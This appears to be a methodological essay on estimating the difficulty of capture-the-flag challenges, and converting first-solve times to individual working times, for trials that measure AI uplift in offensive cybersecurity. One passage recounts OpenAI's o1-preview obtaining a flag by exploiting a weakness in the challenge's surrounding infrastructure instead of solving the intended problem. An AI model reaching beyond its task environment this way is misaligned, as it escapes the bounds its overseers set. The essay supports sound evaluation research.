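A few challenges from Cybench's competitions show how organisers' ratings compare with first-solve times. At Cyber Apocalypse 2024, Flag Command was a "very easy" challenge worth 300 points, according to the players' notes in *Hackthebox CyberApocalypse 2024 CTF Writeup*, and its estimated first-solve time is 6 minutes. CTFtime lists *Primary Knowledge* at 300 points and *Unbreakable* at 350. Their first-solve times are 11 minutes and 2 hours 3 minutes, respectively.

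The point values and first-solve times put the challenges in the same order, with a tie between the two quick ones, but the gaps are very different. Unbreakable took the fastest recorded team about eleven times as long as Primary Knowledge and was worth 17 per cent more points. Three challenges are too few to estimate how often ratings and times rank challenges in opposite orders. MOTP can't be added because its first-solve time was partly guessed from its "easy" label. Two SekaiCTF 2023 challenges, Noisy CRC and Noisier CRC, had first-solve times of 36 and 86 minutes, which weakly supports the agreement in order, since their names suggest that the second was meant to be harder.

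CryptoHack's 17 cryptography challenges from 2021 allow a better test, using solve counts instead of times:

| Label | Challenges | Solve counts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 432 to 1,928 |
| Medium | 7 | 75 to 334 |
| Hard | 1 | 38 |
| Insane | 4 | 18, 18, 20 and 61 |

In 98 of the 99 possible pairs of challenges with different labels, the one with the easier label had more solves. The exception is SpongeBob SquarePants, an "insane" challenge that 61 teams solved, compared with 38 for the "hard" challenge Wii Phit. This agreement is strong, but the labels may have helped produce it by discouraging players from trying anything marked "insane". All 17 challenges belong to one category and come from one group of authors, who probably applied the labels more consistently than a mixed group would.

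Even here, the labels are a poor guide to how far apart the challenges are in difficulty. The most-solved easy challenge had 4.5 times as many solves as the least-solved one, and the ratio was about the same for the medium challenges. But the least-solved easy challenge had only 1.3 times as many solves as the most-solved medium one. Crucible's two "easy" challenges, Bear 4 and Canadian Eh, are also far apart.

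Few published studies test how well challenge authors predict difficulty. The closest evidence comes from *I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, a study of beginners by Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues. A team member with professional experience designing competitions wrote four challenges in binary exploitation (attacking flaws in compiled programs). The designer wanted each to be solvable within an hour but too hard to solve by accident. Four pilot participants tried one challenge each. Two solved theirs too quickly, so the researchers made those challenges harder and checked the new versions with new participants.

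In the main study, participants solved 41 per cent of the challenges they attempted. They had an hour and received a hint every ten minutes, starting with the name of the flaw and ending with individual help. Without the hints, the solve rate would surely have been lower, perhaps close to zero on some challenges. An experienced author missed the target difficulty on two of four first drafts, although some of that could be luck, since each challenge had only one pilot participant. Both times the author overestimated the difficulty, whereas people often expect experts to underestimate how hard their own puzzles are.

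Petrov and Volkov made a similar mistake with AI entrants. They tested one of their own agents on older Hack The Box-style challenges and set the difficulty of the AI vs. Humans competition so that AI would solve about half the tasks. That agent solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven AI entries solved 19. The prediction wasn't far off for the agent they had tested, but it was much too low for stronger ones. A trial designer who calibrates on one convenient group of colleagues could make the same mistake.

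Competition software developers treat misjudged difficulty as a normal problem. CTFd, for example, presents dynamic scoring as a way to reduce the harm when designers misjudge a challenge's difficulty and point value. This reduces the effect on the final team ranking, but it doesn't change the challenge's original difficulty label.

### Choosing a single measure

The solve count is usually the best single measure for comparing challenges from the same event and category that were released at the same time. It uses evidence from many teams and works well when the counts are in the dozens or hundreds. It is also better than first-solve time for easy challenges. Seven of Cybench's 17 Hack The Box challenges have estimated first-solve times between 2 and 11 minutes, so a slow download or the order in which teams opened the files could change their ranking.

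Solve counts are unreliable when they are small. RuneScape had 20 solves and Tetris 3D had 18, but chance could easily reverse that order if the same event ran again. For challenges with only a handful of solves, the first-solve time is probably a better guide if the timing is well documented, because it can still distinguish a challenge that took the first team one hour from one that took twenty. It is a single observation, though, so it is better for grouping challenges roughly than for ranking them exactly.

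Difficulty labels are the best choice when a challenge has no usable competition record, for example because it was written for the trial and never published. They also help with a first pass through several hundred candidates, when reading every scoreboard would take weeks. A label based only on an author's judgement is too coarse for the final selection.

Where two or three measures are available, it is better to compare them before combining them. A disagreement often points to a specific problem that an average would hide:

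| Pattern | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fast first solve, few solves | A specialist recognised the technique, or few teams opened it | Number of opens; solves by teams active in the category |
| Slow first solve, many solves | Late release, a hint, or teams busy with other challenges | Release time; announcements; times of later solves |
| Easy label, few solves | The author misjudged it, the server failed, or it came out late | Solution script; complaints in the chat channel |
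| Hard label, many solves | The author misjudged it, or players found a shortcut | Several players' write-ups |

The first pattern is especially important for an uplift experiment because, if a challenge is quick for anyone who knows a trick and nearly impossible for everyone else, the control arm's result will depend on how many participants happen to know it. An AI assistant that supplies the trick could produce a very large difference between the arms on that challenge. The designer may want to include such a challenge, but should do so deliberately and not because its first-solve time made it look easy.

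When a challenge has a shortcut, its difficulty label and solve count can describe different tasks. Zhang and colleagues recount that when OpenAI gave its o1-preview model a broken CTF challenge, the model obtained the flag through a weakness in the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the intended problem. Competition players can do the same. If write-ups show that most of the 61 solvers of SpongeBob SquarePants used an unintended route, then the solve count measures the difficulty of that route. A designer who closes the shortcut before the trial can no longer use the old count, because the challenge has changed.

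## Correcting for the fastest team: from a first solve to one person's working time

The team that solves a challenge first is the fastest of hundreds or thousands, so even an accurately timed first solve is usually far shorter than an ordinary team's time. The gap depends on the number of teams and, more strongly, on how widely their times vary. Converting a team's time to one person's is a separate problem, because a 30-minute first solve may be the work of one person or four.

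### The fastest of N teams

Suppose that $N$ teams start a challenge together and work independently. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that any one of them has solved it by time $t$. The chance that a given team is still working at time $t$ is $1 - F(t)$. The first solve comes after $t$ only if every team is still working then, so

$$P(\text{first solve later than } t) = (1 - F(t))^N.$$

Setting this to one half gives the median first solve, the time that the winner would beat in half of all reruns of the event. It is the time $t$ at which

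$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-1/N} \approx \frac{0.69}{N}.$$

This is the time by which 0.69 per cent of teams would have finished if there are 100 teams, or 0.069 per cent if there are 1,000.

Converting these percentages into minutes requires assuming a shape for $F$. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, is a reasonable first choice because solve times tend to have a long tail of slow teams. With a median of 4 hours and a log standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of teams take between 1 hour 28 minutes and 10 hours 52 minutes. The fastest 0.69 per cent are at least 2.46 standard deviations below the median on the log scale, so the median first solve with 100 teams is $240 \times e^{-2.46}$, or about 20 minutes. With 1,000 teams the distance is 3.20 standard deviations and the median first solve is about 10 minutes, even though the typical team still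 takes 4 hours.

The number of teams has only a modest effect on the first-solve time. Zhang and colleagues report that the smallest of Cybench's four competitions had just over 500 teams and the largest had 4,493. The median first solve for this challenge would be about 12 minutes at the smallest event and 6.5 minutes at the largest. Because a ninefold increase in teams shortens the time by less than half, a designer who is unsure whether to count registered or active teams can still make a usable correction for $N$.

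### Why no single multiplier works

An ordinary team's 4 hours is about 24 times the 10-minute first solve, and it is tempting to multiply every first-solve time from a 1,000-team event by 24. But that factor holds only for a log standard deviation of 1. In general it is $e^{3.20\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the log standard deviation, so small changes in spread have large effects. The table keeps the median at 4 hours and changes only the spread:

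| Log standard deviation | Middle two-thirds of teams | First solve, 100 teams | First solve, 1,000 teams | Factor for 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 h 26 min to 6 h 36 min | 70 min | 49 min | 5 |
| 1 | 1 h 28 min to 10 h 52 min | 20 min | 10 min | 24 |
| 1.5 | 54 min to 17 h 56 min | 6 min | 2 min | 121 |

Solve times probably vary little between teams on a long but routine challenge, such as working through a large compiled program, because everyone has to do much the same work. They vary widely on a challenge that depends on one obscure trick, because a few teams recognise the trick at once and the rest may search for a day.

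These differences can make first-solve times rank two challenges in the wrong order. Suppose a routine challenge has a median of 2 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.5. With 1,000 teams, its median first-solve time is 24 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the 4-hour challenge in the middle row. First-solve times would make the 4-hour challenge look less than half as hard, although the median team takes twice as long to solve it.

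Published figures on spread are scarce. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, surveyed 29 people who had tried challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. On the three challenges that nearly everyone who tried them solved, the mean times were 1.78, 0.83 and 2.29 hours, with standard deviations of 1.76, 1.07 and 3.10 hours. If the times are lognormal, these figures imply log standard deviations of about 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, and correction factors of roughly 14, 24 and 26 for an event with 1,000 teams. The times are self-reported and only 7 to 18 people tried each challenge, so I wouldn't rely on the differences between the three, but the figures suggest that a log standard deviation near 1 is realistic.

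### How real events depart from the model

Teams at a real event aren't fully independent. Many use the same published tools and have read the same tutorials, so if a standard script works on the challenge, dozens of teams will solve it quickly. A thousand teams may then behave like 100 independent ones, which would raise the median first-solve time from 10 minutes to 20. Some teams also share flags. This can't affect the first solve, because nobody has a flag to share yet, but it makes later solve times too short.

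Teams also start at different times. At AI vs. Humans, the person running Anthropic's model Claude started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic replotted the results as if Claude had started on time and found that it would have placed 22nd of 161 teams, keeping pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes. A team that opens a challenge half an hour late can't be the first to solve it if another team solves it in the first ten minutes. The relevant $N$ is therefore closer to the number of teams that open the challenge soon after its release.

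Differences in skill cause the most trouble. When Petrov and Volkov asked human teams at AI vs. Humans how they had matched the speed of the AI agents, participants credited their long experience as professional CTF players and their familiarity with standard techniques. In the Austrian survey, experts reported a mean of 0.6 hours on a challenge called CorpoFeed, and beginners reported 3 hours. But self-described skill explains only part of the variation. Two beginners solved a challenge called Nokia, and the mean and standard deviation of their times imply that one took about 15 minutes and the other about 10 hours.

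Suppose an event has 50 expert teams with a median solve time of 1 hour and 950 ordinary teams with a median of 4 hours, and both groups have a log standard deviation of 0.5. An expert team will almost always solve the task first, in about 20 minutes. The first-solve time would have been the same without the ordinary teams, so it provides no direct evidence about them. A designer who applied the table's factor of 5 would estimate that an ordinary team needs 1 hour 40 minutes, less than half the true median.

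The lognormal distribution also fits poorly for the fastest and slowest teams. The two-minute first solve implied by the last row of the table is impossible on a challenge that takes most teams hours, because any team needs longer than that to download the files, read the code and write a working exploit. This minimum time probably makes the bias smaller on easy challenges, where the winner spends most of a few minutes reading and typing. On hard challenges, many teams would never find the flag. If more than half would never find it, the median time across all teams doesn't exist, and no multiplier can recover it from the first solve.

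### One person's share of a team's time

Correcting for the fastest team gives an ordinary team's time, but a trial participant usually works alone. If a team of four solves a challenge in 30 minutes, the members' combined working time could be anywhere from 30 minutes, if one member solved it while the others worked on other challenges, to 2 hours, if all four worked on it throughout. The scoreboard entry is the same in both cases.

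In AI vs. Humans, Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once, each on a different challenge. This raises an entrant's ranking, but a single copy still produces each solve, so the solve time needs no correction for team size.

A team's total labour can differ from the time one person would need. If a team of four solves a challenge in 30 minutes, it spends 2 hours of labour. If each member searched a quarter of a large set of log files, one person could do the job in about 2 hours. If each member attempted the whole challenge separately, the team's time is the fastest of four attempts. In that case, with a standard deviation of 1 in log solve time, a typical member would need 2.7 times as long as the fastest, or about 81 minutes.

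Some team solves have no one-person equivalent. Suppose a compiled program contains a weak cipher. A reverse engineer extracts the cipher in 15 minutes, and a cryptographer breaks it in another 15. Somebody with both skills might need half an hour. A web developer with neither might need a week of study, or might give up. Multiplying the team's time by any number doesn't describe what the web developer would have to do.

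The size of the winning team sets an upper limit on the labour, so designers should record it when the scoreboard lists the members. The average team size at an event is a poor substitute. At Cyber Apocalypse 2025, 18,369 players registered in 8,129 teams, an average of 2.3 per team, but the fastest teams may have been much larger. Winners sometimes say in their write-ups who did what, which can narrow the range further.

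Keeping the team as the unit avoids the conversion. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines an AI system's hacking horizon by the time a top professional team of five would take, so an eight-hour task on its scale may contain up to 40 hours of labour. That is a consistent choice for forecasting, but a designer who recruits individuals needs individual times.

Applying both corrections gives a range too wide to choose a session length from. For example, suppose a team of four was the first of 1,000 teams to solve a task, in 30 minutes. With a log standard deviation between 0.5 and 1, an ordinary team would need between 2.5 and 12 hours. If ordinary teams also have four members, the total labour is between 2.5 and 49 person-hours, depending on how many members worked on the task.

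### Evidence from AI time horizons

Studies of AI time horizons offer some evidence about how large the bias is. A time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that an AI system completes with 50 per cent success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure using software tasks. If the human times are underestimated, the horizon will be too.

Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks. The best models had a horizon of 6 minutes, about a tenth of the roughly one hour METR had found for software. Only Cybench had recorded competition times, which were first-solve times. For the other two CTF collections, Peters estimated human times with the help of an AI model, using Cybench challenges as reference points. Any bias in the first-solve times therefore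 carried over to the rest of the longer tasks.

Peters suggested that the speed of elite teams could account for a large part of the gap. This is plausible, because with 1,000 teams a tenfold bias requires a log standard deviation of only 0.72, slightly less than the Austrian survey implies. But other explanations are plausible too. Peters pointed out that hacking often involves long exploration with little feedback, and that one wrong step can ruin an exploit, so models may be worse at it than at programming. Each model also had only one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool calls on the longer challenges.

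Petrov and Volkov estimated one hour for Cyber Apocalypse 2025, using first-access times instead of first solves. Their estimate is ten times as long as Peters's. The fastest-team bias would produce a difference in this direction, but the challenges and AI agents also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bias's effect.

They also tested how much the choice of human experts matters by recomputing the horizon with different percentages of the top human teams as the reference group. The estimates stayed within a similar order of magnitude. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between, say, the top 1 per cent and the top 10 per cent, although estimates of the same order can still differ severalfold. It doesn't show that a first solve is good enough, because even the top 1 per cent of 8,129 registered teams is about 81 teams, and their typical time is much less extreme than the single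 fastest. Widening the group may also change little on hard challenges, because weaker teams rarely solve them and so add no times.

A more direct remedy is to ask professionals. In November 2025, Peters announced a plan to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve data where it existed. The larger study that followed came from Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation. As Clark reports in *Import AI 452* (2026), it covered 291 tasks, with completion transcripts and time estimates that ten offensive-security professionals had calibrated. Miller (2026), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks*, a talk about the project, describes people and models attempting tasks of increasing length. This approach avoids both the fastest-of-$N$ problem and the team problem. (AISI likewise gives each task in its narrow cyber suite an estimated expert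 time.)

The professionals' times still don't represent those of an average trial participant. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered tasks matched to each person's skills. A specialist in binary exploitation should solve a binary-exploitation challenge faster than someone with a general background.

The Lyptus study put the horizons of the strongest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, at 3.1 and 3.2 hours. Some of the increase from 6 minutes reflects better models. The study found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the eight months or so between the two sets of models would raise 6 minutes to about 16. The remaining increase is roughly twelvefold, close to the bias one would expect from first-solve times. However, the tasks and the AI budgets changed along with the human times. Budgets alone can have a large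 effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from two million to ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a large bias. It fitted an item response model, which estimates task difficulty and solver ability together, to the successes and failures of many AI models. It then used METR's tasks, which have human working times, to convert difficulty into minutes, and predicted times for Cybench from AI results alone. For 92.3 per cent of the Cybench challenges analysed, the predicted time was between half and twice the first-solve time. If first solves were ten times too fast, the predictions would probably be around ten times longer than the first-solve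 times.

This result deserves some weight, but it has two weaknesses. Liu and colleagues analysed only the challenges that at least one model had solved within 15 steps, which excludes the hardest ones, where the gap between the winner and an ordinary team is probably largest. The predictions also assume that if a hacking challenge and a software task are equally hard for AI, they take people equally long. Peters thought it nearly certain that models had seen many of these CTF challenges in training. If so, the challenges would be easier for the models than for people, and the predicted human times would be too short. Those times could then agree with the estimates they are compared against because both are too short.

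A tenfold bias fits the arithmetic and the differences between horizon studies, but nobody has measured it by timing ordinary individuals on a large set of challenges with known first solves. The bias is probably smaller on easy challenges than on hard ones. A designer would do better to treat the factor as unknown, between about 2 and 25, than to apply a correction of 10 to every challenge.

### Keeping the first solve and adding later ones

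First-solve times are still worth collecting because they are objective, take almost no effort to record, and are sometimes the only data available, as Peters found when looking for full event logs.

They also work fairly well for ranking challenges within one event, where $N$ is roughly the same for each. Suppose that 1,000 teams attempt two challenges, both with a log standard deviation of 1, and that one takes an ordinary team twice as long as the other. The harder challenge will have the later first solve about nine times in ten. If it takes only 1.5 times as long, the order will be right about four times in five. The ranking becomes unreliable when the spreads differ, as with the routine and trick challenges earlier.

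A scoreboard that lists every solve allows better statistics. The table uses the same model as before, with a median of 4 hours and a log standard deviation of 1:

| Statistic | 100 teams | 1,000 teams | Range in 90% of reruns, 1,000 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solve | 20 min | 10 min | 5 to 15 min |
| Tenth solve | 65 min | 23 min | 19 to 28 min |
| Solve at the 10% mark | 65 min | 66 min | 61 to 73 min |
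| Median team | 4 h | 4 h | 3 h 45 min to 4 h 16 min |

The tenth solve depends much less on luck than the first, but it depends more on the size of the event, because tenth place is the top 10 per cent of 100 teams but the top 1 per cent of 1,000. A fixed percentage of the teams that tried the challenge is better than a fixed place for comparing events.

The median team's solve time would be better still, but it is rarely available because most teams never solve a typical challenge. Later solves also include more time spent on other challenges. The 10 per cent mark is a reasonable compromise for challenges that enough teams solved.

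Two later solves can also replace the assumed spread with an estimate for each challenge. With 1,000 teams, the tenth and hundredth solves come about 2.34 and 1.28 standard deviations below the middle, so they are 1.06 standard deviations apart. If $t_{10}$ and $t_{100}$ are the two times, then

$$\sigma \approx \frac{\ln(t_{100}/t_{10})}{1.06}, \qquad \text{median} \approx t_{100}\, e^{1.28\sigma}.$$

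Suppose two challenges were both first solved at 10 minutes. On the first, the tenth and hundredth solves came at 23 and 66 minutes, which implies a log standard deviation of about 1 and a median solve time of about 4 hours. On the second, they came at 15 and 25 minutes, which implies a log standard deviation of 0.48 and a median of about 46 minutes. An ordinary team would need about five times as long for the first challenge as for the second, despite the identical first solve times.

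This estimate depends on the lognormal shape, and it is much more sensitive to the number of teams than the correction for a first solve is. If only 400 of the 1,000 teams opened the first challenge, the same two times give a median of just under 2 hours instead of 4. A designer who doesn't know how many teams opened it should calculate the median for a low and a high count and keep both figures.

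## Adjusting for the difference between a competition and a laboratory session

Even a good estimate of an ordinary team's solve time applies to competition conditions. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026), in *Poster*, draw on the 20-year history of the Berlin team ENOFLAG and report that some online teams have 50 or more members. A trial participant usually works alone for a few hours, on a supplied machine and on challenges chosen by somebody else. The table lists the main differences and the likely direction of each bias. Most of these directions are inferred, because few studies have measured them.

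| Competition | Laboratory session | Likely bias in the competition record | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players choose their challenges | Researchers assign them | Too easy, judging by those who tried | Can reorder |
| Teams race for rank | Researchers pay people to take part | Too easy where players hurry, too hard where they skip | Can reorder |
| Days to find the flag | A session of a few hours | Too easy by solve count, above all for long challenges | Can reorder |
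| Own tools | Supplied machine | Too easy where the machine lacks something useful | Can reorder |
| Practised players | Recruited novices | Too easy | Partly a uniform shift |
| Free to leave a challenge | Kept on it | Too hard, if teams left before they would have solved it | Probably small |

### Shifts and reorderings

If laboratory conditions slow everyone by the same factor on every challenge, the difficulty ranking and the ratios between solve times stay the same. A designer can then measure the factor on a few challenges and apply it to the rest. A fixed delay, such as 20 minutes to get used to an unfamiliar machine, preserves the ranking but changes the ratios. With that delay, challenges that took 15, 30 and 60 minutes in the competition would take 35, 50 and 80 minutes in the laboratory.

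The ranking changes when the delay depends on the challenge. If the 15-minute challenge needs a program that the supplied machine doesn't have, and writing a substitute takes three hours, the easiest of the three challenges becomes the hardest.

A shorter session can change how challenges rank by difficulty, even if the people and tools stay the same. Suppose one challenge is mostly labour, with a median working time of 4 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Another depends on a trick, with a median of 6 hours and a log standard deviation of 1.5. Given 24 hours of work, nearly everyone would solve the first and 82 per cent would solve the second. In a two-hour session, 8 per cent would solve the first and 23 per cent the second, so the labour challenge would become the harder one.

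### Choosing a challenge and leaving it

Because players choose freely, the people who try a challenge tend to be good at that type of problem. (Some instructors restrict the choice: *Benefits and Pitfalls of Using Capture the Flag Games in University Courses* (2020) describes software that unlocks challenges in a set order.)

Self-selection can reverse the difficulty ranking of two challenges. Suppose a fifth of all players are cryptographers, who solve a certain cryptography challenge 70 per cent of the time, while everyone else solves it 10 per cent of the time. If cryptographers make up 80 per cent of those who open it at the competition, 58 per cent of attempts will succeed. If a researcher instead assigns it to a cross-section of all players, 22 per cent will succeed. A general challenge that both groups solve 40 per cent of the time would look harder than the cryptography challenge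 at the competition but be easier in the trial.

The freedom to leave has the opposite effect, because some teams abandon challenges they would eventually have solved. But people may give up less readily than expected. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (Carreira, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) analysed 525,771 flag submissions by 26,716 people on picoCTF's practice site. Each wrong flag was associated with almost 50% lower odds of solving the challenge, yet the median was three wrong attempts per person per challenge, and some people made more than twenty.

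Carreira and colleagues interpret this as the sunk-cost fallacy, although some of those people may have been making progress. The logs contain no start times, so it's impossible to tell from them how long anyone persisted, and players on a practice site are under less pressure to move on than players in a competition. Still, if many players stay with a challenge by choice, and success becomes less likely the longer they fail, then keeping trial participants on it probably adds few solves.

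In the same logs, 165 of the 378 challenges had at least one person who found the right text but submitted it in the wrong format, usually without the "picoCTF{}" wrapper. On one challenge, these format errors made up 38 per cent of all wrong submissions. A trial's flag checker should accept such answers, or it will record some successful participants as failures.

### Time pressure

Competition can make solve statistics understate or overstate a challenge's difficulty. Practised players who know what to do probably work faster with rivals close behind, so their times are shorter than they would be in a laboratory session. But teams also avoid slow challenges that are worth few points, which can make those challenges look harder than they are.

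Competition teams may skip a challenge they could solve because others earn more points in the same time. Suppose a team has six hours left and could spend four of them on a tedious log-analysis challenge that it is certain to solve, for 100 points. The other challenges are worth 200 points and take two hours each, and the team solves half of those it attempts. Attempting three of them earns 300 points on average, while the log challenge plus one of the others earns 200. A sensible team skips the log challenge, as do most of its rivals, so the scoreboard shows few solves for a challenge that almost anyone could finish in a long enough session. Dynamic scoring weakens this effect because challenges lose value as more teams solve them, which makes a neglected challenge relatively more valuable.

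Most of the experimental evidence on time pressure comes from software work. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers and concluded that moderate pressure tends to speed work up and lower its quality. The effect varies with the task. In one experiment, pressure cut the time needed to maintain undocumented programs by 20 per cent but made no difference for documented ones. In another, people writing database queries under pressure got no faster and produced fewer correct queries. If hacking tasks vary as much, competition would shorten solve times on some challenges and not on others, which could change how challenges of similar difficulty rank against each other.

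The evidence conflicts on who benefits from time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues cite a study of accountants in which professionals improved under pressure and students got worse, but in the program-maintenance experiment the less knowledgeable participants gained more (16 per cent, compared with 6). An earlier review, *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), lists the hypotheses that pressure causes more errors in complex tasks and affects experienced workers less, but also found conflicting reports. This is all indirect evidence about CTFs. A rushed tester who misses a few defects has still done some useful work, but a rushed player who makes a mistake has no flag. Lower quality in a CTF therefore shows up as a longer time or a failure.

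The closest evidence from a CTF concerns how people work rather than how fast. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants who were given an AI assistant in a 24-hour university event. Beforehand, most said they preferred to understand the assistant's commands before running them. During the event, the median gap between a suggested command and the participant's reply with its output was 23 seconds, and the most common way of working was to hand the assistant a whole challenge. Tang and colleagues attribute the change to competitive pressure, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group working without a time limit. People may be just as hasty with an AI assistant outside a competition.

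A direct test would give the same challenges to similar players with and without a scoreboard, but no published experiment seems to have done so. *The World (of CTF) is Not Enough Data* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2019) argues that CTFs are not sufficient for measuring human performance and argues for controlled experiments. Its example is *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues), in which more than 130 professional attackers worked on an assigned network over two days. That study tested the effect of deceptive defences, so it doesn't show how much racing other players affects performance.

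### Beginners and experts on CorpoFeed

The Austrian survey by Schachner and Wachter, of the University of Klagenfurt, provides only a weak basis for converting expert times into novice times. Beginners averaged 3.0 hours on CorpoFeed and experts 0.62, a ratio of about five, but this ratio rests on five people, and the beginners' average isn't really a solution time.

Four beginners tried CorpoFeed and two solved it. Three reported a time, and the published mean and standard deviation are consistent with times of 1, 4 and 4 hours. Going by the individual answers in the study's appendix, the beginner who reported one hour solved the challenge, and the other successful beginner gave no time. Both four-hour times therefore came from beginners who failed. All three experts solved it. Two of them reported a time: one took about 15 minutes and the other an hour.

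The only beginner with a known solve time was as fast as the slower expert. The other two times are censored, meaning those beginners would have needed more than four hours to solve the challenge, if they solved it at all. If each had needed ten hours, the beginners' average would be seven hours and the ratio about eleven. With so few people, the true ratio could also be well below five. The same problem affects a harder challenge, KDF_Dream, where the 3.25-hour average covers four people, only one of whom found the flag.

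The solve rates are more informative. Half of the beginners solved CorpoFeed, compared with all 14 of the more experienced people who tried it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time. Even this comparison relies on volunteers who rated their own skill and chose to try the challenge.

### Novices and experts at the same machine

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study from the 2026 NDSS security conference, Basque, Doria and colleagues recorded people working under conditions much closer to those of a trial. They had 24 self-described novices and 24 experts reverse-engineer two CTF-style programs, one that imitated a server with its own communication protocol and one that was an encrypted file manager. Each participant had AI features for one of the two programs, chosen at random.

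Everyone worked through a browser on the same virtual machine. It offered IDA Pro, a tool that turns a compiled program back into something like source code, but participants could neither run the programs nor use a debugger. Instead of submitting a flag, they wrote an explanation of how to get it, which two researchers scored from 0 to 8. Those who finished both sessions received a $50 gift card. The averages below combine the sessions with and without AI:

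| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Server: time | 65 min | 71 min |
| Server: understanding score | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| File manager: time | 69 min | 70 min |
| File manager: understanding score | 4.2 | 2.5 |

The times are almost the same, although the design team had estimated one hour for experts and two for novices. Participants decided when they were done, and a session counted as finished even if the explanation was partly wrong. The times therefore reflect how long people were willing to work, and only the scores show the difference in skill. A trial with real flags has a clearer end point, but its average times can mislead in the same way if researchers include participants who gave up early.

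The scores are weak evidence that difficulty rankings carry over from one group to the other. Experts scored 1.2 points lower on the file manager than on the server, and novices scored 1.3 points lower, so the gap between experts and novices was about the same on both programs. The evidence is weak because there were only two programs, both from one category, and the designers had built them to be equally hard.

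The study's novices were also not beginners in the usual sense, since they reported an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering and Basque and colleagues had looked for people who already used AI for it. The ban on debuggers shows how a supplied machine can change the task. Basque and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may have lengthened solve times, and it presumably did so most for people who normally test their ideas by running the program.

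### Missing knowledge and hours of work

A novice can fail a challenge because it takes more hours than the session allows or requires a technique the novice has never met. CorpoFeed depends on a standard technique called "ret2win". The program never calls the function that leads to the flag, so the player sends an input long enough to overwrite the address where the program will continue, and redirects it to that function. A specialist in binary exploitation recognises the pattern almost at once, but someone who has never heard of it could study the program all afternoon without solving it. A 15-minute solve time from an expert does not reveal this difficulty.

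The missing knowledge is often more basic. In *Engaging Novices in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Mirkovic, Tabor and colleagues point out that competitions assume participants can code, understand networking and know an operating system such as Linux well. Without these skills, many people can't contribute much, even if they know security concepts from lectures. For a 2015 workshop with 18 students, Mirkovic and colleagues supplied attack tools, mentors and a 50-minute introduction, all of which helped. They also sent out reading material a week ahead, but the students didn't read it carefully or completely. A trial that recruits novices therefore can't rely on a handout to supply the missing knowledge.

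How much an AI assistant adds by supplying a missing technique depends on who takes part. Suppose that one novice in ten knows the technique that a challenge needs, that nine specialists in ten know it, and that everyone who knows it finds the flag. The AI explains it successfully to 80 per cent of those who don't. Compare a challenge of routine labour in a two-hour session, where novices have a median time of 3 hours and specialists 2 hours (with a log standard deviation of 0.5), and AI halves everyone's time:

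| Challenge | Participants | Solved without AI | Solved with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One technique | Novices | 10% | 82% | 72 points |
| One technique | Specialists | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Routine labour | Novices | 21% | 72% | 51 points |
| Routine labour | Specialists | 50% | 92% | 42 points |

On the technique challenge, AI uplift is very large for novices and almost zero for specialists, while on the labour challenge it is similar for both groups. Choosing challenges for their fast first solves can fill a trial with technique challenges, and the measured uplift would then be a poor guide to AI's value for longer work.

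Basque and colleagues found a pattern of this sort. With AI, novices gained understanding about as fast as experts, while experts barely improved. The AI was also better at recognising textbook material than at analysing new code. It gave suitable names to 85 per cent of the functions that implemented well-known algorithms, compared with 66 per cent for humans. For other functions, the figures were 57 per cent for the AI and 65 per cent for humans. Basque and colleagues call the 85-to-66 gap significant but give a p-value of 0.4, possibly a misprint. They also report the novices' rate without AI as 0.04 points per minute in one place and 0.06 in another, so it is unclear how much the rate rose to reach 0.07 with AI.

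At the university competition, one participant with no experience in any CTF category solved several challenges by repeatedly asking the assistant for explanations, and told Tang and colleagues that this would have been impossible without it. Of the participants with little CTF knowledge but high "AI expertise", 91 per cent solved more than one challenge, while 85 per cent of those with neither solved at most one. AI may have filled gaps in the successful group's knowledge, but that group also had more practice at solving challenges, because Tang and colleagues measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. Everyone had access to the assistant, so the comparison can't show what these people would have done without it.

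AI doesn't always remove a knowledge barrier. An expert who reviewed the university logs saw that, on harder challenges, players with little CTF knowledge gave the assistant too little context and then kept pursuing a wrong idea. Schachner and Wachter also studied one AI-assisted novice, Schachner herself, who had worked with computer systems for about six years but had never tried a CTF. She solved CorpoFeed, but it took her 7 hours and 19 attempts, partly because the AI software couldn't operate the debugger properly and she had to calculate the input length by hand. The models she mostly used, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, were far weaker than current ones, so an assistant today would probably do much of that work too.

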